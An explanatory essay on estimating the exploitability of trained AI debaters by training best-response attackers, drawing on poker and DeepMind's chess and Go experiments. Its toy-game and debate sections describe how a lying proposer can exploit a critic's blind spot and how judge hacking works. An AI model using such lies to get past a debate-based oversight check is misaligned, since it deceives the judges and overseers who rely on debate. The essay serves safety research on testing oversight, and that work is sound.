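# Estimating the exploitability of trained AI debaters with best-response attackers

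## Debate as a game, and what exploitability measures

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their overseers to check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and training rewards the side that convinces the judge. The idea is that a debater that lies should lose, because its opponent earns reward by exposing the lie.

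That only works if the opponent has learned how to expose it. Debaters usually learn by playing against each other, so they get no practice refuting lies that neither has tried. Poker researchers faced a version of this problem earlier. They held a player's strategy fixed and calculated how much the best possible opponent could win from it. A strategy's exploitability is how much less it earns against that opponent than optimal play would have earned.

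### The game and its rewards

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, which puts Bali back in the lead. If the second debater hadn't known about expedited passports, Alaska would have won, and nothing in the transcript would have looked wrong.

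The proposal's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this holds, the hope is that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching alone) both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A second hope is that ordinary training can get close to such an equilibrium. The main theoretical result assumes optimal play. Under that assumption, a debate before a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Real debaters have to learn how to play, and they may still play badly after training.

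In recent experiments, the two debaters have different jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic attacks it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judge is a smaller model whose weights do not change during training. It votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct, and the proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favor. The critic receives 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes favor the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

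Because the payoffs always add up to 1, the game is constant-sum rather than zero-sum. Subtracting a half from each payoff makes it zero-sum without changing anyone's preferences. Kenton and colleagues, however, reduce the reward for critiques that exceed a word limit, and with such penalties the two rewards no longer add up to a constant. The formulas below leave out penalties and apply only to the judge's verdicts.

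### Why a steady win rate proves little

In self-play, debaters train only against current copies of each other. Sometimes a single network plays both roles under different prompts, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Self-play is useful because each debater always faces an opponent of about its own strength, and every improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder.

The same feature makes the win rate hard to interpret. If the proposer's win rate levels off at 60%, for example, that could mean either that both debaters are playing optimally in a game that favors the proposer, or that both have settled into a small repertoire of arguments and stopped trying others.

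According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, but self-play may not converge in non-transitive games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to self-play's assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This is true if every agent has a rating and the higher-rated agent wins. In a game with cycles, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, and training can cycle indefinitely.

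Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that when we have observed only a finite set of players, a strategy that looks beaten may belong to a cycle we haven't fully seen. For example, someone who has only seen rock play paper will conclude that rock is worse, and will change their mind on seeing scissors. The paper's mathematics covers symmetric games, and debate between a proposer and a critic is asymmetric, but I see no reason for the point to depend on symmetry.

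Players trained together also tend to adapt to each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained several pairs of agents to play laser tag in a small grid world, changing only the random seed between runs. When they matched agents from different runs, the pair's combined reward fell from 30.44 to 20.03 on one map, a loss of 34.2%, and by 71.7% on a larger map. There was almost no loss in two other games, where the agents had little need to coordinate. Laser tag is not constant-sum, so these figures don't convert into debate win rates, but they suggest that much of a player's apparent skill can depend on playing with the agent it trained with.

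For the same reason, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local from global equilibrium. Diminishing returns from further training are evidence that the debaters have reached a local equilibrium. The paper's safety argument needs an approximately global one, in which neither debater could earn much more by switching to another policy, however different from its current one.

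### Best response, game value and NashConv

A policy is a debater's whole way of playing across all questions, and it may involve chance. When the proposer uses policy p and the critic uses policy c, the proposer's average payoff is V(p, c) and the critic's is 1 − V(p, c).

A best response to the critic c is a proposer policy p′ that makes V(p′, c) as large as possible. A best response to the proposer p is a critic policy c′ that makes V(p, c′) as small as possible. At a Nash equilibrium each policy is a best response to the other. The game value v is what the proposer gets on average when both sides play optimally:

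v = max over p of min over c of V(p, c) = min over c of max over p of V(p, c)

The two expressions agree in any finite two-player game of this kind, provided the players may randomize. Exploitability then measures how far a fixed policy falls short of the value:

exploitability of critic c = max over p′ of V(p′, c) − v

exploitability of proposer p = v − min over c′ of V(p, c′)

Neither number can be negative, and an optimal policy scores zero.

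The term v, the proposer's win rate under optimal play, is hard to determine for debate. In rock-paper-scissors it is obviously even, because both players have the same options. Debate's roles are unequal, and even turn order can matter. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two search programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a classifier acting as judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other against it. With six pixels, and no requirement that the liar commit to one false digit, the honest side won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second. Making the liar commit in advance narrowed the gap between moving first and second to three points. Nobody knows the value of v for a debate in ordinary language.

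Adding the two exploitabilities makes v cancel:

NashConv(p, c) = max over p′ of V(p′, c) − min over c′ of V(p, c′)

NashConv is usually defined as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. That definition is equivalent here because the current win rate V(p, c) cancels out of the sum. Since the critic's best payoff is 1 minus the smallest V, NashConv also equals the proposer's best payoff against the frozen critic, plus the critic's best payoff against the frozen proposer, minus 1. Computing it therefore requires only two best responses, without solving the game.

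Terminology varies between papers. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library for research on games, divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the result exploitability. With two debaters, exploitability under this convention is half the NashConv.

### A toy game

Suppose the proposer can give the true answer T or one of two lies, L1 or L2, and the critic prepares one of two rebuttals, R1 or R2. Each entry is the proposer's chance of winning.

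| Proposer's answer | Critic prepares R1 | Critic prepares R2 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| L2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

R1 is the right rebuttal to L1, and R2 is the right rebuttal to L2. Unlike a critic in a real debate, this one replies without reading the answer. This simplification represents limited capacity, since a model that has practiced only one rebuttal may give it whatever it reads. Irving and colleagues note that limited capacity can make a game with full information behave like one with hidden information.

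The game value is 0.6. The proposer can guarantee that much by always telling the truth. The critic can prevent the proposer from getting more by choosing between the rebuttals with a fair coin toss, because each lie then wins only 55% of the time.

Suppose the proposer never happens to try L2 during self-play. R1 does far better than R2 against L1, so the critic learns R1. Against R1, the truth wins 0.6 and L1 wins 0.2, so the proposer learns to tell the truth. Training settles at (T, R1) with a payoff of 0.6. This is exactly the game value, so every number visible during training is consistent with the debaters having solved the game.

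Freeze the critic and train a fresh proposer against it, and L2 wins 0.9. A fresh critic facing the frozen proposer gets 0.4 with either rebuttal. So

NashConv = 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3

All of it is the critic's exploitability, 0.9 − 0.6, and the truthful proposer has none. The judge is not at fault here, since R2 would have cut L2's win rate to 0.2. (A lie that won 0.9 against both rebuttals would be judge hacking, a win through the judge's own errors. It would raise the game value itself, and two debaters who had settled on it could have a NashConv of zero.)

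A critic is sound if truth is a best reply to it. Suppose the critic plays R1 with probability q. L1 then wins 0.9 − 0.7q and L2 wins 0.2 + 0.7q. L1 does no better than truth, which wins 0.6, when q is at least 3/7, and L2 does no better when q is at most 4/7. The critic is therefore sound when q is between 3/7 and 4/7, inclusive. Truth is the only best reply within this range except at the endpoints, where one of the lies ties with it.

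Self-play doesn't keep the critic inside that range. Against a proposer that always tells the truth, the critic's payoff is 0.4 whatever it prepares, so a critic that once balanced its rebuttals can drift away from that balance without lowering its payoff. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle of this sort, in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to point out lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

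Training can also fail to find the truth. Suppose each side in turn switches to its best response. The proposer responds to R1 with L2, the critic responds to L2 with R2, the proposer responds to R2 with L1, and the critic responds to L1 with R1, which restarts the loop. The proposer never tells the truth in this loop, although that is its optimal policy, because some lie always does better against the critic's current policy.

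A low NashConv does not show that a debater is honest either. Suppose a proposer always lies, choosing L1 or L2 by a fair coin, and the critic also tosses a coin. The proposer wins 0.55 of the time. It could win 0.6 by telling the truth, and the critic can do no better than 0.45, so NashConv is 0.6 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.05. How much dishonesty is compatible with a small NashConv depends on how much lying lowers the proposer's win rate compared with telling the truth, which is only 0.05 here.

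### Two directions of attack

Freezing one debater and the judge leaves the other debater with a single-player learning problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard reinforcement learning then applies, and that the optimal policy is a best response to the frozen debater. The newly trained model is the attacker. If one network played both debate roles, the attacker needs its own copy of the weights, because otherwise training it would also change the frozen debater.

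The attack can train a fresh proposer against the frozen critic, to find lies that the critic misses, or a fresh critic against the frozen proposer, to find flaws in the proposer's actual statements. Buhl and colleagues suggest a version of the fresh-critic attack in which the critic is trained further while the proposer stays fixed.

At (T, R1) the fresh critic finds nothing, because the proposer is telling the truth. Only a fresh proposer can find L2, a lie that the frozen proposer never tells. If training stopped for good, L2 might not matter much, since in Irving and colleagues' design the deployed system can state its answer without holding a debate. But if training continues, a proposer that happens to try L2 will earn 0.9 for it, and training meant to discourage lying will reinforce the lie.

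A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, whether it plays proposer or critic. Training rarely finds the best possible attacker, and no attacker can get a higher payoff against the frozen opponent than the best one would. Timbers and colleagues call the resulting estimate approximate exploitability, and it equals the true exploitability only when the attacker is an exact best response. The bound applies to expected payoffs, so an average over a few debates can still exceed the true exploitability by chance.

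The estimate can miss all of the exploitability. Suppose an attacker playing against the frozen R1 critic samples only T and L1. It finds win rates of 0.6 for T and 0.2 for L1, so it settles on T. The estimate is then 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, when the true NashConv is 0.3. It is easy to build such an attacker by accident, because one that starts as a copy of the trained proposer also starts out never trying L2.

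Averaging can also hide a weakness. V is an average over questions, so if the critic had a blind spot on only one question in a hundred, and exploiting it raised the proposer's win rate on those questions from 0.6 to 0.9, even a perfect attacker would raise V by only 0.003.

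## Exact and local best responses in poker

The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 and ranked programs by having them play each other. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) objected that tournament results are hard to interpret when they are noisy or form cycles. They wanted to measure each program's exploitability instead. Nobody had done this for a serious entrant, because the calculation seemed too large to finish.

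They worked on two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. On each turn a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise, and in the limit version the rules fix the size of every raise. To start each hand, one player must bet a fixed amount, called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Poker researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or milliblinds. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 milliblinds in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 milliblinds per hand.

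Players swap seats after every hand, so neither has an advantage across a pair of hands, and the game value v, which is unknown in debate, is zero. A program's exploitability is therefore what the best response wins from it, averaged over the two seats.

### Calculating the exact figure

Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 game states but only about 10^14 decision points, because each decision point covers all the states that differ only in cards the player to act can't see. The standard way to compute a best response visits every state once, which would take about ten years at three billion states a second. It works back from the end of the hand, weighting each payoff by the probability that the frozen program would have reached that point with each possible pair of private cards. At each of the responder's decisions, it keeps the action with the highest expected value.

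Johanson and colleagues did the same arithmetic in a different order. They walked the much smaller tree of public cards and bets, keeping at each point a list of probabilities, one for every pair of cards the frozen program might hold. The program can't see the responder's cards, so this list is the same for every pair the responder might hold, and they could look up the program's strategy once instead of up to 1,326 times. They estimated that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

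They also saved time at the end of each deal. Comparing every possible hand with every other takes about n² steps for n hands. They instead sorted the hands by strength and kept a running total in one pass, correcting for hands that share a card, which was 7.7 times faster. Treating deals that differ only in their suits as one shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5, though this is valid only if the program plays all such deals identically. The remaining tree split into 24,570 independent pieces that took about 4.5 minutes each, for a total of 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

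### Tournament rank and exploitability

Johanson and colleagues tested several programs from the 2010 competition with their authors' permission. The table gives each program's exact exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, both in milliblinds per hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (IRO version) | −3 | 135 |
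| Hyperborean (TBR version) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

A perfect opponent would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from either version of Hyperborean. PULPO lost only 9 to Rockhopper and won the part of the competition that rewards total winnings, although its exploitability was 399. It traded worst-case safety for better results against weak opponents.

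These figures are exact, so a weak attacker can't explain the mismatch. It is less clear how much the worst case matters in practice. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without a program's complete strategy was unlikely to win even the 135 from the safest entrant.

Johanson and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of building these programs, which was to group similar hands, solve the resulting smaller game, and use that solution in the real one. As the solving algorithm ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the smaller game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. They call this a form of overfitting. Self-play carries a similar risk for debaters, who practice only on the arguments they happen to try.

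In limit hold'em, larger and finer versions of the simplified game gave consistently lower exploitability, and the University of Alberta's competition entries improved steadily over four years. Earlier work on toy poker, by contrast, had found cases where grouping hands more finely made a program much more exploitable.

### Local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the competition's version has more than 10^160 decision points. An exact best response is out of reach. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, settled for a lower bound. Their attacker, local best response, has full access to the frozen program's strategy but looks only one action ahead. It works as follows:

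1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every pair of cards the opponent could hold.
2. After each action by the opponent, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the frozen strategy takes that action with those cards. Then rescale the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it needs no approximation because the attacker can query the strategy.
3. On the attacker's turn, estimate the value of each action on a short list. Assume that the opponent may fold immediately, and that otherwise both players check (decline to bet) or call until the end. Choose the most valuable action, or fold if none is worth more than zero.
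4. Play many hands this way and average the winnings.

For the third step, let P be the chips in the pot and c the cost of calling. Let w be the attacker's chance of winning if the hand goes to the end. If the attacker raises by a, let f be the chance that the opponent folds and w′ the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Then

value of calling = w·P − (1 − w)·c

value of raising = f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + a) − (1 − w′)·(c + a)]

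Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the attacker can check for free, which gives it a 40% chance of winning. Checking is then worth 40 chips on average. Now suppose a bet of 100 makes the opponent fold half the time, and the attacker wins 30% of the time against the hands that stay in. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45 chips, so the attacker bets even though its hand would probably lose if it checked.

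The assumption about checking and calling is crude, but the attacker still plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a valid lower bound on exploitability. The method also takes fairly little computation. Some programs calculate their strategy for all possible hands at once, and testing such a program with n bet sizes takes about n + 1 times as much computation as playing an ordinary match.

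In the 2016 competition, the top three programs beat one another by fewer than 24 milliblinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older versions of Hyperborean. They didn't test the winner because its developers couldn't take part before the paper's deadline. All four tested programs lost more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand to the attacker's best settings, at least four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Even an attacker that could only fold or call won 407 milliblinds per hand from Act1.

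The next table gives the attacker's winnings under different restrictions. When the attacker could choose actions only in the last two rounds, it checked and called in the first two. The "full-cards" program, which Lisý and Bowling tested for comparison, treats every hand separately but is limited to four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. It also played with smaller stacks.

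| Attacker's options | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-cards program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| The four basic actions, last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet options, all rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet options, last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The competition programs simplified the game by grouping similar hands and considering only a few bet sizes. Grouping hands seems to account for most of their losses. The 2014 version of Hyperborean lost 4,789 to an attacker limited to the bet sizes Hyperborean considered and 4,675 to one with 56 options, so adding unfamiliar bets did not increase its losses.

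Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the competition, but its worst result against the attacker was 4,020, compared with 3,302 for Act1. This is weaker evidence of a reversal than Johanson and colleagues' exact figures, because both numbers are lower bounds and a better attacker might find more to exploit in Act1. The order also depends on the settings. With 56 options in every round, the attacker won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

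### Where the local attacker falls short

Lisý and Bowling also tested the attacker on a player that always calls, whose exploitability they could work out by hand. The best reply is to wait for all the public cards and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of all hands, and the attacker wins three quarters of those bets and loses the rest. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it gains an average of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

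Local best response won 34. It bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, and later cards sometimes turned a good hand into a bad one. When Lisý and Bowling made it check and call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

The same short-sightedness explains why local best response won 763 from Slumbot when it could choose its actions in the early rounds, but 3,763 when it could not. When it could, it made large early bets that drove Slumbot to fold before putting much money in the pot. Removing options can therefore help a short-sighted attacker, though it can never help a perfect one, which could already ignore them. Every setting gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, so it makes sense to try several and keep the highest.

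The results for the full-cards program are more worrying. The attacker lost 536 milliblinds per hand when it used the four actions included in the program's model of the game, while a full best response limited to the same actions wins 90. The resulting lower bound of −536 on exploitability is correct but useless, because exploitability is never negative. Someone who saw only this result could have concluded that the program was almost unbeatable.

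With 56 options in the last two rounds, the attacker won 2,403. The program had a plan for only a few bet sizes and treated any other bet as if it were one of them. Lisý and Bowling tried a gentler way of matching other bets to those sizes, but the attacker still won 1,981. The attacker had missed this weakness when it was restricted to the sizes the program had a plan for, just as the toy-game attacker that never tried L2 missed the critic's weakness.

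### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a no-limit program that calculates what to do at each decision instead of storing a complete strategy for a simplified game. The program looks a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of what follows. It played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 milliblinds per hand.

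Local best response couldn't beat DeepStack. The *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* list four settings, under which the attacker lost between 383 and 775 milliblinds per hand. It lost 602 in the setting that targeted the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that either finding DeepStack's weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search, or DeepStack is substantially less exploitable than earlier programs. Their summary table puts the lower bound on its exploitability at zero, with a note that the attacker found no positive bound, and they add in the supplement that the tests don't prove the program flawless.

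The attacker also lost to the full-cards program by a similar margin when it used only familiar bets, although a perfect attacker with the same bets would have won. With the 56 options, it beat the full-cards program but took its heaviest loss against DeepStack. Earlier programs lost heavily because they grouped hands badly and responded poorly to unfamiliar bets. These results are decent evidence that DeepStack doesn't share those two weaknesses, but weak evidence about mistakes that an attacker must plan several actions to exploit.

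DeepStack's strong record against professionals doesn't imply low exploitability either. The supplement uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why. Someone who almost always plays rock will break even against an opponent who chooses at random, but will lose nearly every game to one who plays paper.

### Looking further ahead

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) drops the assumption that both players check and call to the end. Its attacker, continual depth-limited best response, plans the next few actions against the frozen program's known strategy. Beyond that point, it uses an estimate of what each position is worth if both sides play optimally. It then commits to its choices in the part it has solved and moves on to the next part. If the estimates are exact, the attacker never gets less than the game value,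 so it can't produce a uselessly negative bound.

The new attacker won 1,774 milliblinds per hand from a newer version of Slumbot, with a 95% margin of error of 137. Local best response won 1,388, with a margin of 150. The attacker that Timbers and colleagues had trained won 1,259, but they gave no margin. All three used the same four basic actions. Making local best response wait until the later rounds had helped a lot against the old Slumbot, but it didn't help against the newer one.

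Milec and colleagues' attacker did not do better than the learned attacker in every game. In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, they tested both against a player who acted at random. The learned attacker won 98% of the maximum, while theirs won 74% when it looked one action ahead and 97% when it looked five ahead. In Goofspiel, a bidding game, theirs won the full maximum when it looked three actions ahead, and the learned attacker won 95% to 97%.

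Looking further ahead also sometimes made the result worse. An attacker that sees an early mistake may exploit it and so never reach a part of the game where the opponent would have made a bigger one.

### Exploitability in current research

Exact best responses can now be calculated quickly for some fairly large games. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote code that does this in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for each of five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of distinguishable situations. Over 7,000 training runs, they found that specialized algorithms from game theory did not outperform general-purpose reinforcement learning.

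Rudolph and colleagues argue that the usual alternatives are unsatisfactory. Success in tiny games depends on learning precise play in a few recurring situations, whereas in large games a player must handle situations it has never visited. Head-to-head matches have the problem with cycles that Johanson and colleagues raised. Researchers still use matches when exact calculation takes too much computation. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for mid-sized games and match results for large ones. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports exploitability for Leduc and the even smaller Kuhn poker, and match results for Texas hold'em.

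Researchers also use exploitability to judge game-playing algorithms written by language models, as in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) selected algorithms by their game results and checked exploitability only afterwards. One evolved component guessed the opponent's hidden information from the opponent's actions. Adding it raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to a worst-case opponent's ability to mislead the guesses by acting deceptively.

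Researchers still use local best response for no-limit hold'em. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) used self-play to train a program that roughly tied with Slumbot over 900,000 hands. They report a local best response value of −1,623 for the program but don't say which side the minus sign refers to. If positive numbers are wins for the program, as in their match results, then it lost more than twice as much to the attacker as it would have by folding every hand.

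## DeepMind's learned best response in poker, chess and Go

Local best response works only in poker, because its check-or-call assumption has no equivalent in chess or Go. Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind replaced that assumption with a neural network that learns what positions are worth by playing against the frozen program. The method is nearly the same in their 2020 preprint and the 2022 published version, but many of the experiments differ, and some results changed considerably.

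### How the attacker learns

Since a frozen opponent leaves the attacker with an ordinary single-player learning problem, Timbers and colleagues could use the training method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. AlphaZero's network looks at a position and produces an estimate of the final result and a prior, which is a probability for each possible move. A tree search uses both to look ahead. To choose a move, the attacker repeats these steps many times:

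1. Fill in whatever the attacker can't see, such as the opponent's cards, by sampling from the probabilities that the frozen policy implies.
2. Play the game forward. On the frozen player's turns, take a move from the frozen policy. On the attacker's turns, take the move with the highest search score, defined below.
3. Stop at the end of the game and record the result. If the search reaches a new position first, stop there and record the network's estimate.
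4. Update the average result and the visit count of every move along the way.

The search score of a move a is

score(a) = Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that took move a, P(a) is the move's prior, n(a) is the number of simulations that took it, N is the number that passed through the position, and k is a constant. The second term favors moves with a high prior but few visits. After the simulations, the attacker chooses its actual move according to the visit counts. Training shifts the network's estimates toward the results of finished games and its priors toward the visit counts.

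AlphaZero plans as if its opponent chose moves the way it does. The attacker instead predicts its opponent's moves with the frozen policy, so it can plan to exploit mistakes that it would never make itself.

In games with hidden information, the attacker must also use the opponent's actions to work out how likely each hidden state is. Suppose a poker opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, always bets the strong hand, and bets the weak one a quarter of the time. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. If the attacker can beat only the weak hand and must pay 100 chips for a chance at a pot of 200, calling is worth 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100 = −40 chips. A search that kept treating the hands as equally likely would value the call at +50, however long it ran. An earlier search method for games with hidden information had a flaw of this kind,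 and it did not converge to the exact best response even in the limit. Timbers and colleagues fixed this by calculating the exact probabilities with Bayes' rule, as local best response does. This requires the attacker to keep a list of every possible hidden state in memory, which is easy for poker hands but impossible in some games.

The attacker also needs to query the frozen policy during its search. If the policy is slow, the attacker can query a faster imitation of it. If the policy returns only moves and not probabilities, the attacker can query it repeatedly and estimate the probabilities from how often each move appears. Either substitute may weaken the attacker, but the lower bound stays valid as long as the final score comes from games against the frozen policy itself.

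### Tests against known answers

In small games, researchers can calculate the exact NashConv and see how much of it the attacker finds. In their preprint, Timbers and colleagues tested the attacker in Leduc poker and in Liar's Dice, a bidding game with hidden dice. One version of the attacker stored a separate value for every situation in a table, and the other used a neural network. The frozen players either moved at random or had trained for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

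| Game | Frozen player | Attacker | Share of true NashConv found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | Table | 99.58% |
| Leduc poker | Random | Network | 85.86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | Network | 93.31% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | Table | 97.44% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | Network | 94.23% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | Network | 96.84% |

The A2C players were slightly more exploitable than the random ones. A strong opponent is no substitute for an attacker, because optimal play protects a player from losses but isn't aimed at exploiting the other side's mistakes. Timbers and colleagues matched the A2C players against a nearly optimal player, computed with a game-solving algorithm called CFR+. In Leduc poker, that player took only 30% of the winnings available from the A2C player, while the learned attacker took 93%.

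By 2022, the network attacker's result against the random Leduc player had risen to 98%. Timbers and colleagues also stopped CFR+ after ten iterations to make players that respond to the state of the game, and tested the attacker on them. In small versions of Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive, the attacker found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the NashConv.

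Limit hold'em allows a direct comparison with local best response. The table gives milliblinds per hand, added up over the two seats.

| Frozen player | True NashConv | Local best response | Learned attacker, 2020 | Learned attacker, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,310 | 1,610 | 2,270 |
| Random | 8,800 | 5,690 | 8,710 | 7,960 |

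Local best response did well against the player that always calls because that player does exactly what the method assumes. It did much worse against the random player because that player may fold at any later turn, so exploiting it takes planning several steps ahead. In no-limit hold'em, the learned attacker also did much better than local best response against a player that calls or raises with equal probability. The learned attacker won 47.9 big blinds per hand, out of a possible 50 or so, while local best response won 24.4.

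I find the change between the two versions more informative than either set of numbers. A player that always calls has no defenses, yet the 2020 attacker missed almost a third of the possible winnings against it. The 2022 attacker won 97% of them, but its share against the random player fell from 99% to 90%. A good calibration score therefore applies only to the implementation and the kind of opponent tested. In the preprint's tuning experiments, the number of simulations per move had a very large effect, while the network architecture made little difference.

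Most of these opponents were also very weak. A shortfall of 0.05 is about 1% of a NashConv of 4.74 but half of a NashConv of 0.1. Timbers and colleagues note that this makes percentages unstable as the frozen player approaches optimal play.

Slumbot was the strongest poker program DeepMind attacked. DeepMind used its best reproduction of the 2016 version, built from data files supplied by Slumbot's author. Local best response, at its best setting, had won more than three times as much from the original as the learned attacker won from the reproduction. The learned attacker may therefore have missed most of Slumbot's weaknesses, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the reproduction may differ from the original.

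### The attacker that couldn't win at chess

For the preprint, Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero agent to play chess and froze copies at different points in training. The attacker learned to beat the copy frozen after 50,000 training batches but failed against the copies frozen after 100,000 or more. Three separate runs gave similar results.

The agent was not a very good chess player. Without search, its network couldn't beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at its lowest skill level (0 on a scale of 0 to 20). With search, it beat level 5 but nothing higher. A perfect opponent would almost certainly have beaten every frozen copy of the agent, so the attacker's failure to find an exploit is better evidence that the attacker was weak than that the agent was hard to exploit.

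Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won often enough to learn anything. It started from random weights, and a random chess player has almost no chance of beating a competent one. If the chance were one in a million per game, the attacker would have a 90% chance of playing 100,000 games without a win.

The search formula explains why the network learns little from losing every game. When every simulation ends in a predicted loss, Q(a) is the same for all moves, and the search spreads its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. Training then moves the priors toward visit counts that the priors themselves produced, so the network doesn't learn to favor promising moves over losing ones.

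A debate attacker could get stuck in the same way. If a frozen critic refutes every lie the attacker tries at first, and the judge scores them all zero, training has nothing to reinforce, even if a winning lie exists. A judge that gives partial credit would help, because some losing lies would then score better than others.

Timbers and colleagues proposed starting the attacker from a network already trained to predict the results of the frozen agent's games against itself, so that it would begin with some estimate of which positions tend to win. They did not report trying this. The main text of the published 2022 version leaves out the chess experiment, which was the method's clearest failure.

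### Dead stones in Go

The attacker did much better at Go. Even without search, the frozen agent won every game against GNU Go and Pachi, two older, established programs. The attacker learned to beat the frozen agent however many simulations it used per move, although the exploit took longer to find when it used more.

The exploit depended on how Go games end. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the game is over when both pass in a row. Before counting the score, human players remove dead stones, which the opponent could capture at will. Most Go software skips this step and counts every stone left on the board as alive.

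The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full. Then both sides passed, and the software scored the game as a win for the attacker. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and awarded the game to AlphaZero, which had predicted its own win until the end.

AlphaZero's prior for passing was very low, so its search hardly explored the move until late in the game. When it did, the network valued the position after passing at 1.0, a certain win. In one case, further search lowered this value to 0.23, but passing had already collected so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that the agent had encountered boards like this only at the start of self-play and had since forgotten that they lead to a loss. The critic in the toy game could similarly lose the balance between its rebuttals once its opponent stopped lying.

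I would count this as a real weakness, because AlphaZero had a good reply even under the software's rules. If the stones really were dead, it could have captured them before passing and won by either method of counting. In debate terms, this is closer to a missed refutation than to judge hacking. It would have been judge hacking if the software had awarded the attacker the win whatever AlphaZero did. By human rules, though, AlphaZero won those games, and the exploit is not evidence that it misjudges territory or fights badly.

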